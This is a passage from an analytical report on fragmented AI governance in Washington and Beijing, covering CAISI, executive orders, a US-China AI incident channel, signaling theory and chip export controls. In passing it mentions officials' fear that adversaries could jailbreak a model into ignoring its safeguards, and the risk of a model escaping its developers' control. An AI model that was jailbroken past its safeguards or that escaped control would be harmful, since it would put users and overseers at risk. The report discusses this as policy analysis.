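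The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, under Michael Kratsios, has mostly promoted AI. The State Department's bureau for arms control and strategic stability would be the obvious office to run arms-control talks on AI, but neither government put its arms controllers in charge of the Geneva talks in 2024. Diplomacy with China has gone to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent because Trump put him in charge of the trade negotiations that produced the AI dialogue. The Treasury has little history in AI policy, and Bessent's small staff has to coordinate the other agencies that want to take part.

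### The expertise-authority gap

Asia Society's analysts argue that both governments have an "expertise-authority gap": the officials who know most about testing advanced models have little power over decisions about them, and the officials with that power often cannot assess the models. Suppose a laboratory tells CAISI that its next model can find unknown flaws in the software that runs power stations. CAISI's testers can check the claim but can't delay the release. Bessent can tell Chinese officials, but someone else has to explain to him what the model does. Security officials can judge how an enemy would use it, but most lack the regular contact with laboratories that would help them interpret a test result.

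Some distance between experts and decision-makers is normal in any government, but it does harm when the experts' findings don't reach whoever decides. Something like this may have happened in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export regulations to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Officials feared that foreign adversaries could "jailbreak" the model, meaning trick it into ignoring its safeguards. The order forced Anthropic to take its Fable and Mythos models off the market, according to 张 in *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数* ("Trump's newly appointed 'AI tsar' resigns, adding new uncertainty to White House AI strategy"). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the order at the end of the month, once Anthropic's safety plan satisfied him. CAISI did not play a central role even though it belongs to Lutnick's own department, so rivalry between departments can't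 be the whole explanation.

The gap is narrower in some fields. The NSA and the Energy Department have both technical staff and standing in national security, so the government is better equipped to deal with hacking and nuclear proliferation than with a model that escapes its developers' control. Asia Society thinks nuclear, biological and chemical risks may be the easiest early subject for technical talks with China, because neither country wants such capabilities to spread. Cyberattacks are more sensitive, since the United States has accused China of hacking its critical infrastructure.

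The analysts also blame the gap for the end of the Geneva channel after the change of administration, because the officials who ran it had no help from institutions with technical knowledge and authority over advanced models. This is hard to establish from one case, since a new president could have dropped a channel with technical staff just as easily. But the US AI Safety Institute, which had technical staff, survived the same transition and was renamed CAISI.

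### The June 2026 executive order

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, moved authority towards the security agencies. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the agency that protects civilian networks 60 days to design a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order explicitly does not authorise any licensing requirement. The Treasury also leads a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

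Under the order, Commerce has only a consultative role in the testing scheme, through the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body. The order does not mention CAISI, the State Department or the Energy Department. Yet according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), by October Commerce was managing the voluntary reviews, which had covered leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Some of those reviews may have taken place under CAISI's older agreements. Still, a Chinese official who had read only the order would have expected a different department to be managing the reviews.

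Trump had first planned to sign the order on 21 May, and the White House had invited AI executives to attend. He rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Sacks, a venture capitalist, had stepped down as the White House's "AI czar" in March but still advised Trump.

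BGR described the final order as "scaled-back". However, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls the postponed draft nearly identical to it, and *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) says the same of a leaked draft that Politico published on 22 May. Their account is easier to check because it refers to a published text. If they are right, an outside adviser delayed the order for twelve days but changed hardly any of it. That would give some support to both sides of the argument between Krasner and Allison, since Trump chose whom to listen to but the final order kept nearly all of the agencies' text.

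### CAISI's missing director

In April 2026 Collin Burns became head of CAISI. The White House pushed him out after four days because he had been a researcher at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon and with Sacks. The Commerce Department then chose Chris Fall, who had once led the Energy Department's Office of Science. He resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The director of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). CAISI still had no permanent head in early November.

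CAISI has also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, although its work is the same. The change followed Trump's order of 29 September that the government replace the term "artificial intelligence", which the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

In October the administration planned to have three senior CAISI officials report to Kratsios and Cairncross at the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, included two explanations that don't fit together well. A White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce. A senior Commerce official said that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI, which makes the move sound like Lutnick's own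 idea. In November two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

The move could narrow the expertise-authority gap by giving the testers better access to decision-makers. Critics worry that it will instead let the White House soften or suppress the testers' findings. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which has happened, because CAISI has stopped publishing its evaluations. Officials reportedly told it in June to pause publication while they implemented the executive order, and in August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. Beijing has also lost a source of information, since the reports gave foreign governments some idea of what American testers could detect.

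### The autumn task force

In early October, Trump responded to the scattered state of AI policy by announcing another body, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, whom he had also just named AI czar. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) reported that the group would have 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities. That period began when the group adopted its charter on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), so the deadline should fall around 12 February 2027.

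Curi described two camps within the administration. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, have worked behind the scenes for some oversight of advanced models. Sacks and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, worry that oversight would slow development and that regulation would protect the leading companies from competition. Michael is one of the task force's vice chairs, along with Andrew Ferguson and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. The task force commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, which Sacks began co-chairing in March. If he still holds the post, he will help shape the evidence behind the task force's advice.

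The Commerce Department and the White House science office have a separate dispute about who should control AI policy. Curi (2026) covered it in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, reporting from a September meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina. A source familiar with the administration's thinking called the science office a shop of "thinkers" without Commerce's regulatory powers. Kratsios led the first day, with Elon Musk and other guests appearing by video. Lutnick, who led the second, stressed that his guests would come in person. Officials had planned to avoid discussing data centres, partly because Chinese representatives were in the audience, but Kratsios raised the subject anyway, according to the same source. An official could side with Bessent on how much oversight AI needs and with Kratsios on who should provide it, so a foreign government can't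 simply divide these officials into two camps.

The administration denies that it is divided. In September a White House spokesperson called the report of tensions "fake news", and Kratsios told reporters, "We're one team". In October Kupor accepted that people in Washington have different views, but said there was "no daylight between the president and anyone else" on the need to win. Officials who share that aim can still disagree about how to achieve it, so his statement is compatible with the camps that Curi described. Much of the reporting relies on anonymous sources, who may exaggerate a quarrel they are part of. But the abandoned signing in May and the competing explanations of CAISI's move are harder to dismiss. They suggest that the division is real, but not how deep it is.

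The task force produced its first concrete result on 3 December, when SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external auditors and set up internal safety-monitoring teams by the end of the year (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They are to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January. These promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The arrangement leaves more of the knowledge about dangerous models with the companies and the auditors they pay. An American official who had promised to warn Beijing about an incident might first have to learn of it from them. Kupor has also suggested that the task force may recommend dividing AI regulation among several agencies, which would make the present arrangement more permanent.

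### Beijing's ministries and experts

The Cyberspace Administration of China most directly controls which AI services reach the Chinese public. Developers must register generative AI services with it and submit large language models for security assessments. Its head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department, and much of the agency's work is controlling what people read online. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on the party commission that oversees the agency, so Asia Society expects the agency's warnings about AI to reach top leaders quickly.

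The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and technical standards. The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, has gained influence over AI but focuses mostly on data centres and investment. The Ministry of Public Security polices networks and the Ministry of State Security handles intelligence. Their responsibilities both overlap with the cyberspace regulator's. The military has its own route to the leadership, and since 2018 it has run groups in several cities that look for commercial breakthroughs with military uses.

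The officials who talk to the Americans have limited power over these bodies. The Foreign Ministry lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct them, and relies heavily on outside experts such as those at Tsinghua University. The Commerce Ministry, which announced the September dialogue, can use export controls, but the planning agency can overrule it in sensitive cases.

Vice Premier He Lifeng, who oversees trade negotiations with the United States, may have more reach than either ministry. He used to run the planning agency. Another vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, formally supervises it, but according to Asia Society, He keeps influence there through his network. His reach may be a reason for Washington to keep the AI dialogue close to the trade talks, despite the risk that safety measures become bargaining chips.

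China has no agency equivalent to CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025, is a network of research institutes and think tanks supported by senior figures such as the computer scientist Andrew Yao. The network doesn't test models itself, but several of its members do. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on a US trade blacklist since 2025, so working with it would be awkward for American officials. Asia Society thinks talks with Washington could push Beijing to concentrate testing in fewer, more powerful institutions.

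In September 2025, China's national cybersecurity standards committee and computer emergency response centre published a second version of their AI Safety Governance Framework. It covers the misuse of AI in cyberattacks and in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, as well as loss of control over AI systems, and includes a way to grade risks. Negotiators could start from it when they define an incident, a term the September understandings left undefined. But the committee can't promise that the military or the security services will use the same definitions.

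### Fragmented authoritarianism and Xi's centralisation

Political scientists call this pattern of overlapping powers "fragmented authoritarianism." Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg developed the idea in *Policy Making in China* (1988), a study of how China made decisions about oil, coal and the Three Gorges Dam. They argued that authority below the top leaders was divided among ministries and provinces. Many of these had the same rank, and under Chinese rules a body cannot give binding orders to another of equal rank. A ministry that wanted to build something therefore had to bargain for the cooperation of others, and projects dragged on for years or changed along the way. The top leaders could force a decision, but they had time to do this for only a few.

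The main objection is that Lieberthal and Oksenberg described the China of the 1980s, and Xi has since concentrated power in his own hands. Susan Shirk, in *China in Xi's "New Era"* (2018), argued that he had broken with the collective leadership that Deng Xiaoping and his successors built after Mao. Xi leads party commissions above the ministries, including those for national security and cyberspace, and in 2023 the party added one for science and technology. A Chinese official who obstructs an AI agreement that Xi personally wants takes a much greater risk than an American official who obstructs one that Trump wants.

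Asia Society nevertheless calls China's AI system "fragmented by design" and finds that it has become more fragmented since the 2022 Communist Party congress. In its account, Xi has balanced AI responsibilities among senior leaders who check one another, rather than putting one of them in charge. Xi's personal power and the fragmentation below him can therefore grow together, because a leader who wants no rivals has a reason to keep any one subordinate from controlling AI policy. A promise that Xi monitors closely would then be fairly secure, but routine incident reporting would still depend on officials with overlapping duties and no common superior below the top leadership.

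The evidence of division is much weaker for Beijing than for Washington. Asia Society's account relies largely on official mandates and careers, and it qualifies many of its claims about China with words such as "reportedly" and "appears". It shows that Chinese agencies have overlapping responsibilities, which is a reason to expect disputes, but it documents no specific dispute over AI between two ministries.

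Public sources explain personnel changes in Washington better than those in Beijing, as two cases show. When the White House removed Burns from CAISI, American newspapers soon reported who had pushed him out and why. In March 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences dropped Liu Guozhi, a former head of the military's science and technology commission, from its list of members. Outsiders could connect this to the wider purges in the Chinese military, but they could not tell from the list whether his removal had anything to do with AI.

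## How internal splits change what the other side can infer

When several people speak for one government, foreign officials have to work out whose words reveal its policy. Internal division can make this harder, because some of the speakers have no influence over the outcome. It can also make this easier, because rivals within a country have reasons to expose each other's bluffs, and because support for an agreement is more informative when it comes from someone who usually opposes such agreements.

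### What one friendly statement is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a belief given new evidence, can be used to measure the effect. Suppose Beijing initially puts the probability that Washington will comply with an AI agreement at 0.5, and that a unified government makes a friendly statement with probability 0.9 if it will comply and 0.2 if it won't. Of 100 such governments, 50 will comply, and 45 of those make a friendly statement. Of the 50 that won't comply, 10 make one. So 45 of the 55 friendly statements come from governments that will comply, and Beijing should raise its estimate to about 0.82 after hearing one.

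If 60 per cent of American statements come from factions that are friendly half the time regardless of policy, a government that is going to comply produces a friendly statement with probability (0.4 × 0.9) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.66. For a government that isn't, the probability is (0.4 × 0.2) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.38. A friendly statement now raises Beijing's belief that the government will comply only to 0.66 ÷ (0.66 + 0.38), or 0.63.

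| What Beijing hears | Belief if Washington is unified | Belief if 60% of statements are factional |
|---|---|---|
| One friendly statement | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| One hostile statement | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| One of each | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Three friendly statements | 0.99 | 0.84 |

One friendly and one hostile statement from a divided government barely change Beijing's estimate of the chance that it will comply. The same pair from a unified government lowers that estimate, because in this example a unified government that means to comply rarely says anything hostile, while one that means to cheat is friendly fairly often. An analyst who mistakes a divided government for a unified one will therefore be too pessimistic after mixed messages (0.36 instead of 0.49) and much too pessimistic after a single hostile one (0.11 instead of 0.35).

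Three friendly statements from a divided government are about as informative as one from a unified government, but only if they are independent. Three speeches by the same Treasury official are closer to one statement than to three. Beijing would also rarely know that the factional share was 60 per cent rather than 20 or 90. Not knowing who makes policy does more damage than the disagreement itself. If Beijing could tell which speakers make policy, it could ignore everyone else, and a friendly statement from a policymaker would again be worth the full 0.82.

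### Seeing a plan where there was none

People tend to see another state's behaviour as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than it is. The political scientist Robert Jervis proposed this in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) and developed it in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. He attributed the tendency mostly to unfamiliarity, arguing that officials see only the outcome of another government's decisions and so look for a rational purpose behind it. Allison and Halperin later described the same tendency.

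A related tendency makes the error worse. Jervis argued that when another state does what we want, we overrate our influence on it, and when it does something harmful, we tend to think it meant to. Together these habits can make an agency's blunder look like bad faith. Suppose a Chinese military laboratory breaks into an American AI company's servers a week after the incident channel opens, without telling the diplomats who negotiated the channel. American analysts assume that someone senior ordered the break-in, conclude that Beijing wanted the channel as cover, and report less through it. The Chinese diplomats, who know nothing about the break-in, see the Americans reporting less for no apparent reason and start to doubt their intentions.

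Jervis's example was a dispute over Samoa in the late 1880s. The American and German governments were trying to settle it while their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy, so both became more suspicious.

A state can also be too optimistic about what another government will do. It gets most of its information from that government's foreign ministry and may mistake the ministry's view for the whole government's. In 1918 the Allies wrongly believed that Japan was ready to intervene in Siberia without American consent. Their ambassadors had talked mostly to the Japanese foreign minister, Motono, who was in the minority that favoured doing so. Chinese officials who learn about American AI policy mainly from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent could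 make the same mistake.

Jervis called these claims hypotheses and illustrated them with episodes he had picked, which show that the error happens but not how often. He also warned against treating every suspicious reading as irrational. Evidence about another state's intentions usually fits several interpretations, and an official who fears misplaced trust more than an unnecessary quarrel may sensibly lean towards suspicion.

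### A missile test and a stealth fighter

Two surprises from the Chinese military, in 2007 and 2011, are the usual modern examples of an agency acting out of step with its government. In January 2007 China fired a missile into one of its ageing weather satellites and scattered thousands of pieces of debris in orbit. China had been calling for a treaty to keep weapons out of space, so the test looked like bad faith. The Foreign Ministry took nearly two weeks to confirm the test. Stephen Hadley, President George W. Bush's national security adviser, wondered publicly how high in the Chinese government people had known of it and approved it.

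The evidence that China's leaders knew about the test is fairly strong. The military had tested the same weapon at least twice in the previous two years without hitting a satellite, and such a programme needs years of funding. President Hu Jintao chaired the commission that commands the armed forces. Gregory Kulacki and Jeffrey Lewis, two American specialists who interviewed Chinese experts for a 2008 article, concluded that the leadership had approved the test but had given little thought to how other countries would react. American officials had also watched the preparations and decided not to protest beforehand, so Beijing had one less warning of the likely response. Most likely, the government carried out the test deliberately but had not prepared its diplomats to explain it.

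The second case is harder to settle. In January 2011 Robert Gates, the US Defense Secretary, visited Beijing to repair military relations, which China had suspended a year earlier over American arms sales to Taiwan. The Chinese air force's new J-20 stealth fighter made its first test flight hours before he met President Hu Jintao. Gates asked about the flight, and American officials said afterwards that Hu and the other civilians in the room seemed not to have known about it. Gates said Hu told him the flight had been planned in advance and was unrelated to the visit. A few days later Gates spoke of signs of a disconnect between China's military and civilian leaders.

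Hu certainly knew about the aircraft. Photographs of it taxiing had been on Chinese websites for about two weeks, and an air force does not build a new stealth fighter without its commander's knowledge. He may still not have known the date of the flight, which would be ordinary bad coordination rather than an army defying its leader. It's also possible that he knew and pretended not to, since that let him keep both the display of strength and the friendly visit.

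These cases fit Jervis less well than people usually suppose, because Hadley and Gates both raised the possibility that China's government was divided rather than following a single plan. In 2007 that possibility was probably wrong, at least in its strong form. They may have been offering Beijing a way to save face rather than saying what they believed, but the cases suggest that officials can overrate a rival's divisions as well as its unity.

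With the numbers used above, a hostile act that the leader ordered should cut the belief in compliance from 0.5 to 0.11. An act by an agency whose conduct reveals nothing about policy should leave it at 0.5. An analyst who thinks the two explanations equally likely should end up at about 0.31. A government caught doing something hostile therefore gains from looking disorganised, and if its counterpart always accepts that excuse, it will use it again. But the excuse also makes the government's promises less credible. If Hu really could not control the timing of a test flight, his promises about the armed forces were less reliable, however sincere he was.

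### Why open opposition can make a threat believable

The opposing case starts from politicians who disagree in public and compete for votes. *Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises* (1998), by the political scientist Kenneth Schultz, models a crisis in which a government and an opposition party each declare publicly whether they support using force. The foreign rival hears both before deciding what to do, and voters later judge the parties by the outcome. Adding a strategic opposition lowers the chance of war in the model because it helps reveal the state's true preferences.

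The mechanism depends on the parties' rivalry. A government that threatens war has an incentive to exaggerate its willingness to fight. The opposition knows roughly what the government knows and wants to replace it. If the opposition expects a successful and popular war, it supports the threat to avoid having opposed a victory. If it expects a failure, it publicly opposes the war so that it can benefit from voters' anger later. The foreign state can learn from this choice because the opposition has no interest in helping the government. Levy and Mabe, in *Politically Motivated Opposition to War* (2004), describe two effects. The opposition's support has a "confirming effect" that makes a genuine threat more believable. The prospect of dissent has a "restraining effect", because a government that expects the opposition to expose a bluff is less likely to try one.

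In Schultz's model, a democracy makes fewer threats than other states but is more likely to carry out those it makes. An authoritarian government can't gain credibility from another party's support, because everyone expects support from a party that isn't allowed to dissent. Ramsay, in *Politics at the Water's Edge* (2004), reached a similar conclusion with another model, in which the opposition's message is credible because democratic competition is public. He opened with a complaint about the effect of the Labour Party's speeches during the Suez crisis of 1956, when Labour opposed the British government's use of force against Egypt.

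Levy and Mabe doubt several of Schultz's assumptions. Schultz assumes that the opposition has the same information as the government, cannot prevent a war, and cares only about winning office. Real oppositions often have other concerns. In July 1914 the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, at first opposed war with Serbia because he thought victory would concentrate power in Vienna at Hungary's expense. A foreign analyst who took his opposition as a sign that Austria-Hungary expected to lose would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Tisza agreed to war once the Austrians declared they would annex no territory.

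Levy and Mabe also point to the burst of patriotic support that leaders often get at the start of a war. If an opposition always goes along with it, the rival learns nothing from its support. Schultz answers that such bursts are usually brief, and smaller when the opposition dissents. Levy and Mabe reply that an opposition may then have reason to resist even a war it expects to be popular, to deny the government the benefit. Shea, Teo and Levy (2014), in *Opposition Politics and International Crises*, went further by modeling an opposition that controls some political resources and can therefore limit the government's options directly. Such an opposition both informs the rival and weakens the government. They applied the model to the undeclared naval war between the United States and France in 1798.

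Schultz's argument applies only in part to AI promises. He modelled threats, and he assumed that opposition parties had seen the same intelligence as the government. Most members of Congress know much less about the most advanced AI models than the companies and a few agencies do, and CAISI has stopped publishing its evaluations. The opposition can't credibly vouch for a promise if it can't check whether the government is keeping it. The argument applies even less to disputes between agencies. Rival officials may know a great deal, but they mostly speak anonymously, and voters don't punish them for being wrong.

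### What hawks and doves pay for a treaty

Richard Nixon built his career on anti-communism, then went to Beijing in 1972 to meet Mao Zedong. Political scientists have since argued over whether only a hawk, meaning a politician inclined to confront foreign rivals, can make peace with them. On this view, the public trusts a hawk's judgement that a deal is safe because a hawk would not otherwise have wanted it. A dove, who prefers cooperation, might have made the same deal even if the rival planned to cheat.

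Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium* (2018), argued that doves can make such deals too, but at a higher price. In their model a president, a specialist senator and the senator whose vote decides ratification each weigh arms spending against its benefits. If their country spends a share *m* of its resources on arms and the adversary spends *n*, each politician's payoff is

(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *n*)

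The first term is the resources left for use at home. The second is the country's share of whatever the two states are competing for, multiplied by *g*, which is higher for more hawkish politicians. Suppose both states spend a quarter of their resources on arms. A politician with *g* = 1 is content with that level. One with *g* = 0.64 would like to cut spending to 15 per cent even if the adversary made no cuts.

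The president and the specialist know whether the adversary will keep its side of a treaty, but the deciding senator does not. If the president is a dove who would want to cut arms anyway, the treaty is no evidence that the adversary is trustworthy. The specialist can solve this problem by endorsing the treaty, and can demand concessions in return, typically more spending on weapons the treaty does not limit. The senator can still learn something from the size of those concessions, because a hawkish specialist would demand much larger ones to endorse a treaty with an adversary that would cheat.

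Kreps and colleagues tested this on two pairs of nuclear treaties with Moscow, each with one Republican and one Democratic president.

| Treaty | President | Main price of support at home | Result in the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I agreements, 1972 | Nixon (Republican) | New submarines and bombers, which the White House wanted anyway | 88–2 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter (Democrat) | Faster growth in the defence budget | Withdrawn without a vote |
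| Moscow Treaty, signed 2002 | George W. Bush (Republican) | Almost none | 95–0 |
| New START, 2010 | Obama (Democrat) | About $85 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear forces | 71–26 |

After failing to win over two prominent senators, Carter turned to Sam Nunn, a Democrat whom colleagues trusted on military questions. Carter had proposed increasing defence spending by 3 per cent a year after inflation, but Nunn and two colleagues asked for at least 4 to 5 per cent. Carter resisted for months, then announced about 4 per cent on 12 December 1979. Two weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter gave up on ratification.

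Obama needed at least nine Republican votes for the Senate to approve New START. He promised $80 billion for nuclear modernisation in May 2010 and added about $4 billion in November, after large Republican gains in the midterm elections. His officials had at least thirty exchanges with Senator Jon Kyl, the Republicans' main voice on the treaty, but he turned against it anyway. They then won over another Republican, Bob Corker. Only 32 per cent of the Republicans who voted supported the treaty, although its terms were much like those of the Moscow Treaty, which had passed unanimously seven years earlier.

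Four treaties are a small sample, and the treaties in each pair differ in more than the president's party. Relations with Moscow were better in 1972 than in late 1979, and Russia invaded Georgia in 2008, between the Moscow Treaty and New START. The treaty that Carter withdrew supports the argument only if it would otherwise have passed. The political scientist Dan Caldwell believed it would have passed in August 1979. Nunn is also an imperfect example of the hawkish specialist, since his voting record placed him slightly to the left of the deciding senator. And the model can't distinguish a senator who distrusts a dove from one who wants to deny the other party a success. Still, the difference between the Senate votes on the Moscow Treaty and New START is large and hard to explain by the treaties' terms.

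The senators in this model are judging Moscow, but a foreign government judging Washington has to draw a different inference. When Obama agreed to spend $85 billion for a treaty, Russian officials could conclude that he wanted it badly, which makes the spending something like a costly signal. But the money went into American nuclear weapons. According to Kreps and colleagues, Moscow does not seem to have objected to the spending that Carter and Obama offered, perhaps because both sides expected arms control to push effort into other areas. China might be less tolerant of such concessions to domestic critics. A president with a reputation for softness towards Beijing might have to tighten limits on chip sales to win support for an AI agreement, and Chinese officials could easily take those limits as proof that the agreement was insincere.

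The hawk's advantage also depends on voters. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argued that a leader who faces no real elections has little need to persuade the public, so an unelected dove is free to pursue cooperation and more eager than a hawk to do so. The officials to whom an unelected leader answers, if any, usually know the foreign situation for themselves and don't need a hawk's reassurance. Goldfien studied the end of the Cold War under Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, and the peace between Egypt and Israel under Anwar Sadat and Menachem Begin. In both cases, an elected hawk made peace with an unelected dove, and each leader had reasons to prefer that kind of partner. Because both cases are successes with the same pairing, they can't show how often other pairings fail. They do suggest that Washington should not wait for a Chinese hardliner to vouch for an AI agreement.

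### Telling evidence from noise

Division helps a counterpart when it can identify the speakers and knows which way each of them normally leans, because a statement that goes against a speaker's usual leaning is more informative. Suppose an American senator who nearly always opposes agreements with China would endorse one with probability 0.3 if the United States was going to comply and 0.02 if it was not. His endorsement should raise Beijing's estimate of the probability of compliance from 0.5 to 0.94. A senator who backs almost any agreement might endorse it with probability 0.95 if the United States was going to comply and 0.8 if it was not. Her endorsement would raise the estimate from 0.5 to only 0.54, but her opposition should lower it to 0.20.

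The speaker must also know something about the government's real intentions and have something to lose by misleading people about them. An anonymous official who tells a reporter that a deal is dead may meet neither condition. The counterpart also has to work out why a hawk now supports the agreement. He may believe that it serves American interests and will last, or he may have noticed that it requires nothing or expect his own government to ignore it. The 0.02 in the example assumes that such cynical endorsements are rare, which is doubtful for an agreement as vague as those the United States and China have made on AI.

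A government that hides its internal disagreements may be no easier to read than one that airs them. If Chinese officials would make the same friendly statement whether or not Beijing meant to comply, hearing it should not change anyone's view of Beijing's intentions, however many ministries repeat it. Beijing has to pick out the useful statements from many American ones, while Washington has fewer statements to interpret but less reason to believe any of them.

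### May and September 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to an AI dialogue in May 2026. Beijing announced it, but two months later Washington had still issued no matching statement. The Asia Society Center for China Analysis interpreted the silence as an early sign that the two governments' institutions were not equally ready, but a Chinese official could just as well have interpreted it as reluctance.

The more disorganised Beijing thought Washington was, the less the silence should have worried it. Suppose Beijing initially saw a 50% chance that the American government was willing, and that an unwilling government would stay silent 90% of the time. If a willing and well-organised government would stay silent only 10% of the time, the silence should cut Beijing's estimate to 10%. If a willing but disorganised one would stay silent 60% of the time, because nobody had settled who was responsible, the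 estimate should fall only to 40%. The dialogue took place in September, so the more charitable reading, that Washington was willing but disorganised, proved more accurate, at least on the narrow question of whether the Americans would take part.

The American statements in September were harder to reconcile. On Sunday 20 September Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as saying he wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats". Two days later Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On Thursday morning, before meeting Xi, Trump posted that he wanted to leave the subject where it was, that China's position was the same, and that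 "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, saw an early sign that the administration's public position and its diplomacy did not fully match.

Neither statement was much of a surprise, and Beijing's view would have changed little over the week if it had just counted one as friendly and the other as hostile. Bessent favours some oversight of advanced models and was running the talks, so he would probably have proposed something similar whether or not Trump was going to support it. Trump had resisted calls to slow AI development, arguing that this would help China catch up, so his speech against global controls was predictable.

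The two positions are also compatible if Trump did not consider the incident channel a guardrail, since a warning line does not limit what anyone builds. In that case, his remarks were evidence against an agreement to restrain AI but only very weak evidence against the channel. Chinese officials who did not distinguish between the agreement and the channel would have underestimated how likely the channel was.

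American specialists were not much better placed. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met. Late that night the White House published the fact sheet that promised the channel and a standing dialogue. It was the most informative American statement of the week because it came from the office of Trump, who had seemed opposed. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that Trump had directed the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), which would explain most of the apparent contradiction. That may well be true, but a negotiator has good reason to claim the president's backing, so the same statement from Trump would have been stronger evidence.

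Washington also had trouble inferring Beijing's intentions. After the Sunday talks, the state news agency Xinhua reported only that the two sides had discussed issues "relating to AI". The next day, Stanciuc (2026) noted in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal. On Thursday, hours after Trump had described China's position as leaving things alone, Xi appeared with him at the White House and said that AI must always remain under human control. Xi's statement is equally consistent with a plan to restrain China's laboratories and a wish to look responsible to the developing countries China is courting. Nobody in Beijing publicly disagreed with Xi, but in China that is not evidence that everybody agreed with him.

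Stanciuc reported that the negotiators had kept chip export controls out of the September talks, although loosening them was among Xi's main requests that week. Chinese officials had to judge American intentions on export controls from what the Commerce Department was doing.

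## Chip export controls from 2025 to 2026

American export rules limit which AI chips companies may supply to China. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, enforces them through licences. It normally refuses applications for some chips, a policy called "presumption of denial", and reviews applications for others case by case. It also keeps the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations that suppliers may not serve without a licence. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the bureau has expanded the chip controls "in fits and starts" since October 2022 to keep Chinese companies from obtaining the computing power that frontier models need.

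Computing power largely determines who can train the most advanced models, so Chinese officials who watch Washington restrict it may suspect that a proposal for joint restraint on AI is another way to hold China back. The Bureau of Industry and Security can also change the rules very quickly. According to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), a 2018 law lets it issue a final rule without advance notice or public comment. A single rule signed by an under secretary can therefore unsettle an understanding that trade negotiators may have spent months reaching.

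That has happened several times since 2025. Each time, the agency may have been acting on its own, President Trump may have changed his mind, or Washington may have been applying deliberate pressure.

### The Huawei guidance of May 2025

On 12 May 2025, the United States and China agreed in Geneva to cut most of the tariffs they had imposed on each other that spring. The next day BIS warned companies that using advanced Chinese chips, including some of Huawei's Ascend processors, risked violating American export controls. Possible penalties included imprisonment, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. BIS reasoned that the chips probably depended on American technology that Huawei had no licence to use. In its press release, BIS at first warned against using the chips "anywhere in the world", but the Commerce Department removed that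 phrase within days.

China's commerce ministry said the guidance seriously undermined the Geneva consensus, and on 21 May it threatened legal action against anyone who helped enforce the guidance. The published Geneva text contained no American promise about export controls, so American officials could say they had not broken the agreement. Beijing seems to have assumed that the United States had made an unwritten promise to add no new restrictions during the truce.

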